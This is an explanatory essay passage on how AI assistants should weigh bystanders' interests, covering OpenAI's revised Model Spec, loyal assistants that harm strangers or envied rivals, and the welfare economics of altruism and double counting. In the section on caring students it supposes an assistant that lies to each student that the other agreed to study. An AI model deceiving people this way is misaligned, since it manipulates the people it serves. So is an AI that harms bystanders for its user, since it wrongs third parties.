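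OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version has five headings: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report that compares the text with the August version, says OpenAI presents the five values partly as a way of handling the tension between what benefits an individual and what benefits society.

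OpenAI's strictest protection for other people is a set of red lines that forbid anyone to use its models for purposes such as terrorism, child abuse, persecution or mass surveillance. Below these, the Spec gives each rule a level. A user can set aside a user-level rule by saying so explicitly, but nothing said in a conversation can override a root-level rule. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules are defaults that users or developers can change, while OpenAI keeps firm limits for cases where people need protection.

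The value of care covers more everyday matters. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises it as paying attention to the circumstances of those affected, following the relevant social and professional norms, and doing work people can rely on. 日本時事新聞 adds that those affected include people who appear in the work or who later use or depend on the result. If Alice asks for a report on her team, for example, the model should take some care over what it writes about Bob.

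Another rule, on side effects, requires the model to have explicit and specific permission before carrying out a request that would affect other people worse than social norms allow. This was a root-level rule in August but is now a user-level one, so the user can give the permission. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) regrets the change. He also passes on an assessment from Opus, one of Anthropic's Claude models, that the change makes no practical difference given what users could already do.

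Either way, the arrangement is odd for bystanders. Suppose a delivery that Alice's assistant is arranging would block Bob's driveway all day. The assistant should check first, but with Alice rather than Bob. Alice can't permit it to cross the red lines, and the root-level rules also cover breaking the law and exposing private information. Within those limits, Bob again depends on how much Alice cares about him.

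Another passage that Mowshowitz quotes describes a user about to send an angry email. The model may point out that the user could regret it, but should leave the decision to the user. The stated reason for pausing is to let the sender reflect, so the recipient's feelings would have to be considered as part of care.

Anthropic's counterpart for its Claude models is Claude's constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's principles and rules of action, and thinks the gap has widened. With rules, Bob can look one up and complain when a model breaks it. A model with a good character might notice his blocked driveway even if nobody had written a rule about driveways, but he would find it harder to prove that it had let him down. For now he can't rely on the rules either, since OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

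### Small losses

Duties work best against serious harms and can miss small ones spread across many people. Suppose Alice's assistant books tables at ten restaurants for Friday and cancels nine of them an hour before dinner. This saves her five minutes of deciding, but ten strangers each lose a minute looking for somewhere else to eat. The assistant has broken no law, and the strangers won't know why the restaurants were full.

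A machine that added up everyone's well-being would weigh the ten minutes strangers lose against the five Alice saves, and make a single booking. A machine loyal to Alice would make a single booking only if her caring factor towards strangers were above 0.5, which is a lot to ask. If everyone had a loyal assistant that made extra bookings once a day, each person would save five minutes and lose ten.

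A rule against exceeding social norms may not do much to stop an AI assistant from booking ten restaurant tables for its user. Few people do this by hand because it is tedious, so there has been little need for a norm against it. Assistants remove the tedium before people have had time to develop a norm.

Defenders of the view can reply that negotiated norms are meant for problems like this. Everyone in the example is five minutes worse off, so everyone has a reason to accept a rule of one booking per dinner. Restaurants could also start charging for late cancellations. And a company whose assistants serve millions of people can see a pattern that no single user would notice. These are good answers for restaurant tables, but each solves only one problem, and only after somebody has noticed it. The machine that adds up well-being would have avoided the problem without a rule, provided it could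 estimate the strangers' losses.

### Envy within the rules

This view deals well with a bystander's envy. An assistant would be useless if it refused to help Alice apply for a promotion because Bob would be jealous, and hardly anyone thinks she has a duty to him not to apply. Her assistant can therefore ignore his envy without working out how strong it is or whether he also has a fair complaint.

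The user's own envy is a harder case. If Alice's only feeling about Bob is envy, a loyal assistant has a reason to make him worse off by any means consistent with its duties. It might bid up the price of a house that he wants and she doesn't, or wait until after the deadline to tell him about a job that would suit him. Neither act is a crime, and the second may not even break a social norm.

The natural reply is that a good assistant doesn't obey every request. Many human assistants would refuse to bid on the house, and a norm for the role could forbid actions whose only benefit to the user is somebody else's loss. This norm would filter hostile preferences, but only in what the assistant does for its user. Alice could also easily evade it by saying that she likes the house.

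### People without an assistant

The restaurant rule was easy to agree on because everyone had an assistant and everyone lost without it. Suppose instead that Alice has an assistant and Bob doesn't. The 100 units go to whoever claims them first, except for 30 that Alice's assistant has a duty to leave for Bob. If Alice is selfish, her assistant claims the other 70. If Bob had an equally good assistant and was just as selfish, each might end up with 50. Alice's assistant does nothing wrong in either case, but Bob is 20 units poorer for not having one.

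Russell's idea of tying a machine's loyalty to its price could widen such gaps, because people who paid more would get more loyal machines. OpenAI says that AI should be "freely available", which would help Bob, though a free assistant may be less effective than an expensive one. The people in Somalia whom Robbie would feed are among the least likely to own a robot.

Defenders can answer with a division of labour. A defence lawyer should serve the client without weighing the client's freedom against the prosecutor's disappointment, while judges and legal aid are there to keep the trial fair. Similarly, assistants could serve their users while governments made sure that everybody had a decent assistant, taxed the people who gained most, and paid for robots to go where they could do the most good.

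This is a reasonable answer in a country whose government can and will do these things. It is weaker for Somalia, because Harriet's government answers to Harriet and her fellow voters. The public bodies also can't avoid adding up different people's preferences, since their job is not to serve one person. An agency that divides a thousand robots among fifty towns has to decide whether a town should get fewer because the other forty-nine dislike it.

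## Does counting concern for others count some people twice?

A public agency that adds up everything people want, including what they want for each other, may unintentionally give some people extra weight. Mori reports that the economist Paul Milgrom raised this objection in *Is Sympathy an Economic Value?* (1993). If Bob's mother cares about what Bob consumes, his consumption is counted once through his utility and again through hers. Milgrom was discussing surveys that ask people how much they would pay for public benefits, and he wanted officials to add up only what each person would pay for the benefits they themselves receive.

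Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, makes the same objection with a numerical example. A man cares only about himself, and a woman has a caring factor of 0.5 towards him. Society must choose between two outcomes.

| | His own well-being | Her own well-being | Her utility | Sum of own well-being | Sum of utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Y | 6 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 |

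Adding utilities favours Y, and adding each person's own well-being favours X. Ng thinks X is clearly right. In X one person has 7 and the other has 2, while in Y one has 6 and the other has 2. Anyone who thinks it doesn't matter who gets which amount should prefer X, however much they dislike inequality. Y has the higher sum of utilities only because the woman cares about the man, which makes the sum count his well-being one and a half times, and even she would choose X.

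Ng compares this with laws against neglecting children, which make parents give a child's welfare its full weight when they would otherwise give it too little. A law that made the child's welfare count for more than the parents' would overcorrect.

### A safety measure for Bob

Whether the extra weight changes a decision depends on what Bob's mother cares about and who pays. Suppose a safety measure costs 120 units of money and is worth 100 to Bob, and a unit is worth the same to everyone. His mother has a caring factor of 0.5 towards him. Carol is a stranger whom nobody else cares about.

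| | Bob | His mother | Carol | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob pays, and his mother cares about his whole welfare | −20 | −10 | 0 | −30 |
| Bob pays, and his mother cares only about his safety | −20 | +50 | 0 | +30 |
| Carol pays | +100 | +50 | −120 | +30 |

If nobody cared about Bob, the total would be −20 in every row, and the machine would reject the measure.

When Bob pays and his mother cares about his whole welfare, she regrets the cost to him as well as welcoming his safety. He loses a net 20, so she loses 10. Her concern increases the size of the total by half but can't change its sign. If the measure had cost 80, the total would have been +30 instead of +20, and the machine would have bought it either way.

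If she cares only about Bob's safety, she ignores the bill. Her 50 units outweigh his loss of 20, so the machine makes him buy something he doesn't want.

When Carol pays, the mother's concern for Bob still changes the decision, even if she cares about his whole welfare in just the way he would wish. A measure that takes 120 from Carol now goes ahead if it is worth more than 80 to Bob. If Bob had to pay 120 for a measure that protected Carol, it would need to be worth more than 180 to Carol, because his mother would regret his loss too.

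Concern for others therefore changes the machine's choice when the concern is paternalistic, or when one person gains and another loses. If the gain and the loss fall on the same person and the concern is purely altruistic, the machine will make the same choice whether or not it counts that concern.

### Putting a price on safety

Governments face this problem whenever they decide how much to spend on safer roads or cleaner air. They often use the value of a statistical life, which is what people would pay in total for small reductions in risk that prevent one death on average. If 10,000 people would each pay £300 to lower their own risk of dying by one in 10,000, the value is £3 million. Dickie (2018) notes in *Self-protection, altruism and the value of statistical life* that agencies in the US, Canada, the EU and the UK routinely use figures based on what people would pay for their own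 safety.

The figures could be much higher if they included concern for others. *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society* (Bergstrom, 2004) describes a survey by Viscusi, Magat and Forrest in Greensboro, North Carolina. People there said they would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as for themselves alone, and about six times as much to reduce it for the whole country.

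Bergstrom uses another Alice and Bob, who live together and are fond of each other, to explain why adding such sums can go wrong. For an extra $250 a month, they could rent a larger apartment with a study for her and a lounge for him. Each values their own room at $100 a month and would pay $50 a month for the other to have theirs. If only their own rooms count, the benefits total $200, which is less than the extra rent. If their concern for each other also counts, the benefits total $300, and the apartment appears well worth renting.

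But if they split the $250 rent, each pays $125 for a room worth $100. Each is $25 worse off and sorry about the other's loss. The $300 figure includes each person's pleasure in the other's room but not their regret at the other's rent.

Bergstrom's general test is whether some way of dividing a project's cost would make everyone better off. If everyone is purely altruistic, such a division exists whenever the amounts people would pay for their own benefit alone (their private valuations) add up to more than the cost. The project can then leave each person better off in their own life, and because people wish each other well, they will also be glad that the others gain.

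The converse needs more conditions. A mother with a caring factor of 1.5 would pay 120 for a measure worth only 100 to her son, but she would be happier to give him 100 in cash and keep the other 20. Bergstrom points out that when a transfer of money alone would please everyone, combining it with a small, entirely wasteful project can make the project seem to benefit them all. He therefore assumes that no such transfer is available. He also assumes that each person's benefits show diminishing returns, that people don't favour extreme divisions of well-being over balanced ones, and that further units of the public good cost at least as much as earlier ones. Under these conditions, providing more of a public good can benefit everyone only if the private valuations of a small increase add up to at least its cost.

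To apply the test to Bob's safety measure, suppose he and his mother had to pay for it themselves, and she cared about his whole welfare. If Bob paid nothing, he would gain 100 units, and she would pay up to 50 for that. If he paid 100, the full amount the measure is worth to him, he would gain nothing overall, and she would have no reason to add anything. However they divided the bill, they would never willingly pay more than 100 between them, so her concern doesn't raise the most the family would pay. At a cost of 120, the measure passes only if someone like Carol is made to pay.

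If his mother instead cares only about Bob's safety, she would pay up to 50 even if he paid a great deal, so together they would pay up to 150. If he paid 85 and she paid 35, each would be 15 units better off. Her concern adds real demand for the measure, and the injustice in the second row of the table comes from charging Bob the full cost.

This fits the main result of Jones-Lee's *Altruism and the Value of Other People's Safety* (1991). Within a utilitarian framework, officials should take full account of what people would pay for others' safety if and only if those people care about nothing else in the others' lives. Andersson and Lindberg (2009) contrast this with Bergstrom's 1982 result that a statistical life has the same value among pure altruists as among purely selfish people.

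Most parents probably care about their children's money as well as their safety, though not always equally. Let $s$ be the weight Bob's mother puts on his safety and $m$ the weight she puts on his money. If the measure is worth $b$ to Bob and he pays its cost $c$, the total is

$$(1+s)\,b - (1+m)\,c$$

The highest cost that a machine adding utilities would accept is therefore $b(1+s)/(1+m)$. For a measure worth 100 to Bob, this gives:

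| What his mother cares about | Weight on safety | Weight on money | Highest acceptable cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| His whole welfare | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Only his safety | 0.5 | 0 | 150 |
| Mostly his safety | 0.5 | 0.25 | 120 |
| Only his money | 0 | 0.5 | 67 |

*Paternalistic Altruism and the Value of Statistical Life* (Jones-Lee, 1992) extended the analysis to more kinds and degrees of concern. Bergstrom reports that some of the resulting values lie between the private figure and the full one, as in the third row. The last row shows that concern can also lower the value of safety. *Estimating an Altruism Adjusted Measure of the Value of a Statistical Life* (Long, 2013) therefore allows that the usual estimates may be too low or too high.

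*The Value of Human Life* argues that agencies are wrong to ignore what people would pay to protect others, because some of this concern is about safety alone. That is a good reason to find out what kind of concern people have, but a weaker reason to charge Bob 120 for something he values at 100, since his mother could show how much she wants it by paying the remaining 20.

### When concern makes no difference

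Other economists have looked for conditions under which an analysis that includes other-regarding preferences reaches the same conclusions as one that assumes people care only about themselves. Under such conditions, officials could safely treat everyone as selfish. Mori cites Winter (1969), Dufwenberg and co-authors (2011) and Eden (2024), who give such conditions in various settings.

In a simple sum of utilities, one such condition is that everyone receives the same total amount of pure altruism, though real affection isn't spread so evenly. If Carol also had a mother with a caring factor of 0.5, every person's weight would be 1.5, which leads to the same decisions as giving everyone a weight of 1. Charging Carol for Bob's safety would then give 150 − 180 = −30, and the machine would reject the measure, as it would if nobody cared about anyone.

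Another condition is that everyone else pays exactly what a project is worth to them. *On Misrepresentation of Altruistic Preferences in Discrete-Choice Experiments* (Johansson and Kriström, 2021) shows that a pure altruist then behaves like a selfish person. The others end up no better or worse off than before, so the altruist pays only for her own benefit.

Surveys rarely meet this condition. In Johansson and Kriström's example, an altruist and a selfish neighbour each have 20,000 to spend, and a project would improve their environment by one percent. The project is worth about 198 to the altruist for her own sake and 394 to the neighbour. If a survey-taker asks whether she would vote for the project if both paid the same amount, she says yes to anything up to about 264, because the neighbour would still gain at that price and she values his gain. An official who took 264 as her private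 valuation would overstate it by a third. If the neighbour cared more about money, so that the project was worth only about 132 to him, she would say no to anything above 159, and the official would understate her valuation by a fifth.

Johansson and Kriström suggest asking one group only what a project is worth to them personally, and asking another group what they would pay for it in total and why. Researchers could then use the first group's answers to estimate what the project is worth personally to the pure altruists in the second. This depends on people knowing their own motives well enough to report them.

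### Is the mother's joy a second benefit?

Bergstrom reports that the economist Michael Hanemann disputed Milgrom's conclusion that officials should leave concern for others out, arguing that a valuation based on altruism is as legitimate as any other. One can also argue that the mother's joy is itself a benefit. If Bob is safe and his mother sleeps better, both of their lives have improved, so counting both improvements does not count anyone twice.

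Ng agrees about the joy but denies that all concern is like this. Affective concern, which he calls "minding", is a feeling. Bob's mother is happy when he does well and miserable when he doesn't, and Ng counts this because it is part of her own well-being. Non-affective concern, which he calls "concerning", is the weight she gives to Bob's welfare in her choices beyond any effect on how she feels. Ng excludes it because the sum of everyone's well-being already includes Bob's in full.

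Economists told Ng several times that non-affective concern couldn't exist, since anyone who chooses to help must be happier for having helped. He answers with a thought experiment in which the Devil gives you two seconds to press one of two buttons. The first gives you a life with 1,000 trillion units of happiness and sends everyone else to hell. The second gives you 999 trillion units and everyone else a pleasant life. If you press neither, everyone goes to hell, including you. Whichever button you press, you will forget this world and never hear of anyone in it again, so you will feel neither guilt nor satisfaction. Ng expects most people to press the second button, although the first would make them happier.

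The example shows that such a choice makes sense, but not how much everyday kindness works this way. Ng thinks that feelings are the more common and usually the stronger motive, though he also thinks that many parents would help a child even when the warm glow of helping didn't compensate for what they gave up.

To show why feelings should count, Ng imagines a lottery to decide which of two people must die. They are the same age and equally capable, but the first is single with no close friends and the second has many relatives who love her. He thinks most people would hope the second survives, because her death would cause more suffering. He also objects that Dworkin's rule seems to dismiss a mother's grief for her child as an "external" preference, even though she may suffer more from grief than she would from starvation.

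Under Ng's distinction, whether Carol pays depends on how much of the mother's 0.5 is feeling and how much is a judgement about what Bob should have. If it is all judgement, the total is −20 and Carol keeps her money, but if more than 0.2 is feeling, the total is positive and she pays. The total reaches +30 if it is all feeling. Ng's distinction removes the double counting, but people still gain an advantage from being loved. Dworkin's complaint that people shouldn't lose out because others care less for them therefore applies to Ng's lottery as well.

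Hostile feelings are also a problem for Ng's view. He would exclude malice that doesn't affect how Alice feels. But if Bob's failure delights her, or his success makes her miserable with envy, those feelings count as part of her well-being for the same reason a mother's grief counts as part of hers. Ng allows that officials may have to ignore many such feelings in practice because counting them would have bad side effects, which is close to Smart's position.

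### Dworkin's swimming pool

Dworkin had also complained of double counting in the 1970s, before he wrote about Sarah and her admirers. He imagined one person who wanted a swimming pool to use, and others who never swam but supported building it for him. Dworkin called counting their support a "form of double counting".

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied in *Between Utility and Rights* (1979; included in Nino's 1992 collection *Rights*). Hart says real double counting would be giving a Brahmin two votes and an Untouchable one. In the pool example, the swimmer's preference and his neighbour's each count once. Leaving out the neighbour's preference would be "undercounting", and presumably just as bad.

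Hart also discusses the 1967 law that relaxed England's ban on homosexual relationships. He thinks it may well have passed because heterosexual liberals who had nothing to gain outweighed heterosexuals who wanted to keep the ban. He doesn't see how the losing side could complain that counting the liberals was unfair. Dworkin's rule would have led to the same law more directly, since it excludes the preferences of those who wanted other people's relationships banned as well as those of the liberals.

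Ng is adding up how well people's lives go, so he is right that counting Bob's well-being again under his mother's name is an error. Hart is adding up what people want, so he is right to include what Bob's mother wants too. The double-counting objection therefore can't settle which total a machine should use.

Ng, Hart and Dworkin would treat the non-swimming neighbour differently. If he enjoys hearing children play in the pool, Ng would count his pleasure. If he simply thinks the town ought to have a pool, Ng would leave that opinion out and Hart would include it. Dworkin would exclude his support in either case.

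Hart also notices that the charge of double counting doesn't fit hostile preferences. *The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy* gives double counting as Dworkin's reason for ignoring preferences about others, but its example is a wish that another person be poor. Counting that wish gives less weight to the other person's interest in money. Filtering out hostile preferences therefore needs a separate justification, such as Harsanyi's argument from goodwill.

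Dworkin later relied on equal concern instead. If Hart is right about the counting, Carol needs either an argument from equal concern or a right to keep her money. She would lose a vote on Bob's safety measure by two to one, with each vote counted once.

### What a machine would have to know

To apply Ng's distinction, a machine would need information about how Bob's mother would feel as well as what she would choose. Her choices can show how much weight she gives his welfare, but not how much of that weight is happiness she will feel. Ng says the two usually go together, so the machine would have to predict her mood under each outcome and compare its strength with how much the money matters to Carol.

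It would also need to know what she will find out. If she never learns that Bob was in danger, protecting him doesn't affect her feelings, and Ng's total stays at −20. If she has been lying awake worrying about the danger, the measure may relieve her greatly. But, as on Smart's view, a comforting lie would relieve her as much, and a machine could make the measure look more worthwhile by frightening her first.

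Bob's own valuation can include a further double count. Suppose the measure is worth 80 to him for his own sake, and he would pay another 20 because he thinks his mother should be spared the worry. Her relief is worth 30 to her. If a machine asks Bob what the measure is worth to him, he will answer 100. The machine then adds his mother's 30, gets a total benefit of 130, and charges Carol 120. But Bob's extra 20 was for his mother's relief, which the machine has already counted in her 30. Without that 20, the total benefit is 110, which is less than the 120 Carol would pay, so she should not be charged.

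## What changes when people care about each other's happiness

When Bob's mother stops worrying, Bob is happier too, and his happiness may cheer her further. Russell's two-person model leaves out this further effect because each person in it cares only about the other's own well-being. Jamison (2011) argues in *Games with Synergistic Preferences* that this is inconsistent if people care about each other's happiness. Bob's happiness includes his feelings about others, so a mother who wants him to be happy should respond to all of it. Jamison makes an exception for companies, which probably care about each other's profits but not about the feelings those profits cause.

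*Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue* presents the problem as a puzzle about Romeo and Juliet, who love spaghetti and each other. Each has a happiness meter on the abdomen that the other can read through flimsy clothing. The reading on each meter depends on the reading on the other.

### Solving the two equations

Let $a$ now be the weight Alice puts on Bob's whole utility, and $b$ the weight he puts on hers. Then

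$$U_A = w_A + a\,U_B$$

$$U_B = w_B + b\,U_A$$

Putting the second equation into the first gives $U_A = w_A + a\,w_B + ab\,U_A$. Collecting the terms in $U_A$ and dividing by $1 - ab$ gives

$$U_A = \frac{w_A + a\,w_B}{1 - ab}$$

and similarly $U_B = (w_B + b\,w_A)/(1 - ab)$.

Suppose $a$ and $b$ are both 0.5 and each person's own well-being is 10. Each then has a utility of 20, compared with 15 in Russell's model. Jamison describes people reaching such a figure in rounds. Alice and Bob both start at 10. Each sees the other at 10 and rises to 15, then sees the other at 15 and rises to 17.5, and so on towards 20.

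The feedback makes both people happier, but it doesn't change what either would give up for the other. Simon, Saari and Keller (2020) point out in *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models* that this feedback doesn't lead even very altruistic people to want the same things.

### Why the product must stay below 1

If both weights are 1.2, the formula gives Alice and Bob a utility of −50 each, since 10 + 1.2 × (−50) = −50. If each person's own well-being rises from 10 to 11, their utilities fall to −55, and if it drops to zero, their utilities rise to zero. The formula therefore makes two people who enjoy life and care deeply about each other appear to prefer being worse off, and a machine that relied on it would choose zero well-being for them over 10.

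Round by round, Alice and Bob each go from 10 to 22, 36.4 and about 54, and never settle. The −50 satisfies the equations, but the process moves away from it. *Games of Love and Hate* (Ray and Vohra, 2020) quotes the economist David Pearce on a similar case with weights of 2. If one person loses a unit, the other loses two, the first then loses another four, and the losses keep growing.

When Alice's utility rises by one unit, Bob's rises by $b$, which raises hers by another $ab$, and the cycle repeats. If $ab$ is below 1, each round adds less than the one before and the total is finite. If $ab$ is 1, every round adds the same amount, and the equations have no solution when both people have some well-being of their own. Whether the total is finite depends only on the product, so a mother can put a weight of 2 on her son's utility as long as he puts less than 0.5 on hers.

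Mutual hatred can also make the model fail, because two negative weights have a positive product. Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Affective interdependence and welfare*, note that when two people both love or both hate each other, the model works only if their feelings aren't too strong. The mutual malice of −1.5 that made the machine in an earlier example waste its 100 units would give a product of 2.25, which is above 1. If one person loves and the other hates, the product is negative and the formula gives sensible signs, but the rounds settle only if the product is above −1.

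In Russell's model, two friends fight over a restaurant bill when the product of their caring factors is above 1, which is the case that feedback excludes. Hori's *Non‐paternalistic Altruism and Utility Interdependence* (2001) studies voluntary gifts between people who care about each other. A Japanese version, *利他性と効用相互依存*, gives an example in which two people can pass money back and forth. If the product of their caring factors is above 1, they never reach a division that neither wants to change.

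Such friends may well exist, but a model of them must assume that each cares about the other's own well-being rather than the other's whole utility.

### From two people to three

Adding the two utilities gives

$$U_A + U_B = \frac{(1+b)\,w_A + (1+a)\,w_B}{1 - ab}$$

The weights in the numerator are the ones in Russell's model. Dividing both by the same positive number doesn't change their ratio, so a machine that serves only Alice and Bob splits the 100 units as before.

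A third person can change this. Suppose Alice cares about Bob and Bob cares about Carol, each with a weight of 0.5, and nobody cares about anyone else. In Russell's model, the weights on Alice, Bob and Carol are 1, 1.5 and 1.5. With feedback, Alice cares about Bob's whole utility, which includes half of Carol's well-being. A quarter of Carol's well-being therefore counts toward Alice's utility, which raises Carol's weight to 1.75.

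The table compares the two models when own well-being is the square root of a person's share.

| Who cares about whom | Weights in Russell's model (Alice / Bob / Carol) | Carol's share of 100 | Weights with feedback | Carol's share of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice about Bob, Bob about Carol (0.5 each) | 1 / 1.5 / 1.5 | 41 | 1 / 1.5 / 1.75 | 49 |
| Alice and Bob about each other (0.5 each) | 1.5 / 1.5 / 1 | 18 | 2 / 2 / 1 | 11 |
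| Alice and Bob about each other (0.9 each) | 1.9 / 1.9 / 1 | 12 | 10 / 10 / 1 | 0.5 |

In the last two rows, Alice and Bob are a couple and Carol is alone. Feedback multiplies both their weights by the same number. This made no difference when they were the only two people, but now it leaves Carol with less. If the couple's concern for each other came close to the limit, they would get almost everything.

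In the first row, Alice may never have heard of Carol. Heifetz and colleagues give a similar three-person example, in which the solved equations represent one person as "seeing through" a friend's friendships to someone she may not know exists. This makes sense if Alice catches Bob's moods, because Carol's good fortune then cheers Alice up whether or not she knows the cause. But if Alice only wants Bob's own life to go well, there is no reason to add anything for Carol.

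Bell and Keeney object that feedback counts the same value over and over. Simon and colleagues reply that solving the equations together gives one consistent answer. That removes the infinite regress, but the machine still counts Carol's well-being 1.75 times, which is the kind of double counting that Milgrom and Ng objected to.

### Larger groups

For any number of people, let $J$ be a matrix (a table of numbers) in which row $i$ lists the weights that person $i$ puts on everyone else's utility, with zeros on the diagonal. If $U$ and $w$ are the lists of everyone's utilities and own well-being, then $U = w + JU$, and the solution is

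$$U = (I - J)^{-1}w$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the rounds settle, this equals $w + Jw + J^2w + \dots$. The term $Jw$ is direct concern for other people, $J^2w$ is concern that passes through one intermediary, and so on. A machine that adds up everyone's utility gives each person a weight equal to the sum of their column in $(I - J)^{-1}$.

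*Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (Bergstrom, 1999) showed that such systems behave well when $I - J$ has a "dominant diagonal". This means we can choose a unit of utility for each person so that nobody's utility would change by as much as one unit if everyone else's changed by one unit at once. The example of the devoted mother meets this condition if her utility is measured in a larger unit than her son's. The paper also extended the theory to an infinite sequence of generations that can care about each other.

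With more than two people, checking each pair isn't enough. Suppose three friends with equal well-being each give the others' utilities a weight of 0.6. The product for any pair is only 0.36, but each friend's weights add up to 1.2, and the formula makes each one's utility minus five times their own well-being.

Very weak goodwill can have the same effect in a large population. If the eight billion people with caring factors of one billionth cared about each other's whole utilities instead, each person's weights would add up to about 8, and the model would break down.

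A machine therefore can't measure someone's caring factor from their choices and use the same number in the feedback equations. Suppose three friends each put a weight of 0.4 on each of the others' utilities. Solving the equations shows that each friend will give up one unit of well-being whenever another gains more than one and a half. A machine observing their choices would infer a caring factor of two-thirds, which is correct in Russell's model. But if it used two-thirds in the feedback equations, each friend's weights on the other two would add up to 1.33, and the machine would calculate that all three prefer to suffer.

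### Doubts about the scale

Even when the equations have a sensible solution, Hori, in the Japanese version of his paper, calls it unrealistic that a person who consumes very little can have an arbitrarily high utility because other people are happy. Suppose Bob is starving. His own well-being is 1, and he puts a weight of 0.5 on his sister's utility, which is 10,000. His utility is then 5,001, so a machine that gave priority to the people with the lowest utilities would help almost anyone else first. Hori's 2001 paper also covers models that relax the assumption behind this result.

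Simon and colleagues give solutions for a version in which each person's weights add up to one. If Alice puts $\alpha_1$ on her own well-being and the rest on Bob's whole utility, and Bob does the same with $\alpha_2$, then

$$U_A = \frac{\alpha_1 w_A + (1-\alpha_1)\alpha_2 w_B}{1-(1-\alpha_1)(1-\alpha_2)}$$

with a matching formula for Bob. This version can't make people prefer misery, and it has a solution unless both of them put nothing on their own well-being. If each puts 0.5 on their own, Alice's utility is two-thirds of her own well-being plus one-third of Bob's. His is the reverse, so the total weight on each of them is 1. Carol, who is alone, also has a weight of 1, and the couple's advantage disappears.

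Even when the weights each person gives to their own and others' happiness must add up to one, the result can still favour selfish people. *Empathetic Decision Making in Social Networks* (Salehi-Abari, Boutilier and Larson, 2019) presents algorithms that recommend one option to a group, such as a restaurant for a family of four. In the paper's numerical example, the other three people care a good deal about the third person, who keeps only 0.2 of their own weight and gives 0.6 to the fourth person and 0.2 to the first. The fourth person keeps 0.8.

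If people care only about each other's own tastes, the third person has the largest weight, 1.5, and the fourth has 1.4. If they care about each other's whole utility, most of the concern for the third person passes through to the fourth, so the third person's weight falls to 0.65 and the fourth's rises to 2.36. When only first choices count, this shift changes the recommendation from the third person's favourite to the fourth's.

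Salehi-Abari and colleagues also ran simulations in which ignoring people's concern for each other often led to worse group decisions. But they scored decisions by utilities that include this concern, so ignoring it could never have produced a higher score.

Dziewulski and Woźny (2026), in *On pure altruism*, object to using utilities in such models at all, because a parent's choices can depend on an arbitrary decision about how to measure a child's utility. Suppose a parent has 100 units to share, the parent's own well-being is the square root of what they keep, and they put a weight of 0.5 on the child's utility. The parent gives 20 units if the child's utility is the square root of the gift, but 99 if it equals the gift. Both scales describe a child who always prefers more money to less. The child's choices between gambles could show which scale fits better, but not how large a unit of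 the child's utility is compared with a unit of the parent's.

Dziewulski and Woźny use rankings instead. They represent a parent by a rule that maps the child's preferences to the preferences the parent will act on. One parent is more altruistic than another if the child would always prefer the first parent's choices, whatever the child wants. From this they derive a test for altruism. To pass, the parent must follow the Pareto principle, departing from their own core preferences only when these conflict with the child's.

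This approach doesn't require a unit of happiness, but it covers only the child's influence on the parent. Dziewulski and Woźny leave two-way concern for later work. The approach could help an assistant that serves one parent, but a public agency couldn't use it to decide how to weigh one family against another.

### How caring people act

The models so far describe how people feel about outcomes, but a machine also has to predict which outcomes their choices will produce. The economist Kenneth Corts describes two students who would both study if they were selfish, but may both choose not to if they care about each other.

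This could happen with an exam that makes an unprepared student look bad next to a prepared one. Suppose the exam affects Alice's and Bob's own well-being as follows.

| | Bob studies | Bob doesn't study |
|---|---|---|
| Alice studies | Alice 3, Bob 3 | Alice 3, Bob 0 |
| Alice doesn't study | Alice 0, Bob 3 | Alice 2, Bob 2 |

A selfish Alice studies no matter what Bob does, because she gets 3 if she studies and 2 or 0 if she doesn't. A selfish Bob also studies, so they each get 3.

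Suppose each has a caring factor of 0.8. If Alice expects Bob not to study, studying is worth 3 to her and not studying is worth 2 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6, because she doesn't want to show him up. Bob reasons the same way, so neither studies, and each one's own well-being is only 2. Both would be happier if both studied, but neither wants to be the only one who does. If each expects the other to study, both will, so their affection creates a coordination problem that selfish students wouldn't have. This problem can arise at any caring factor above 0.5. Caring about each other's whole utility doesn't change the trade-offs when there are only two people.

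A machine that knew how much the two people cared about each other might predict that they would both study, since that is best for both. It would be wrong if they had settled on not studying. An assistant working for both could get them to study by telling each that the other had agreed to.

Concern for others can also prevent bad outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two selfish players does better by betraying the other, but if both do, they end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Jamison finds that an altruistic player may cooperate even with a selfish one.

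Ray and Vohra prove that problems like the students' can't arise if people affect each other *only* through their happiness and the feedback is well behaved. Once nobody can gain by changing only their own action, no other outcome would make everyone happier, even if the people hate each other. In the linear model, Alice's actions then affect Bob only through her own well-being, $w_A$, so she does what is best for $w_A$ and he does what is best for his own, $w_B$. Raising both utilities would require raising at least one person's well-being, but each person's is already as high as they can make it.

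The theorem doesn't cover the students, because Alice's studying directly lowers Bob's result if he is unprepared. Ray and Vohra don't suggest that the situations it covers are common. Heifetz and colleagues find that when affection leads to a result that everyone would like to change, people's actions also affect each other more directly, for example because they share a limited supply.

Gifts among three or more people are one such case. As Hori notes, giving then becomes a public good, something that benefits people whether or not they pay for it. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a caring factor of 0.6 towards Carol, who is poor, and each could give up one unit of well-being so that Carol gains one. If Alice gives alone, she loses 1 and gains only 0.6 from Carol's happiness, so she keeps her money, and so does Bob. If both gave, each would lose 1 and gain 1.2, and all three would be better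 off. A machine that observed only the lack of gifts might conclude that nobody cared, even though Alice and Bob would both have welcomed a joint gift.

Affection can also make people less demanding. UVA Magazine describes a study in which economists tried to predict divorces from how happy spouses were and how happy each thought the other was. Their model assumed that spouses bargain over the gains from marriage, so even a fairly happy couple could split up if one of them demanded too much. The model predicted more divorces than happened, and the economists concluded that they had left out love. A husband who overestimates how happy his wife is may still not demand more from her if he would be sorry to see her worse off. Children or the cost of a second home might also have kept the couples together.

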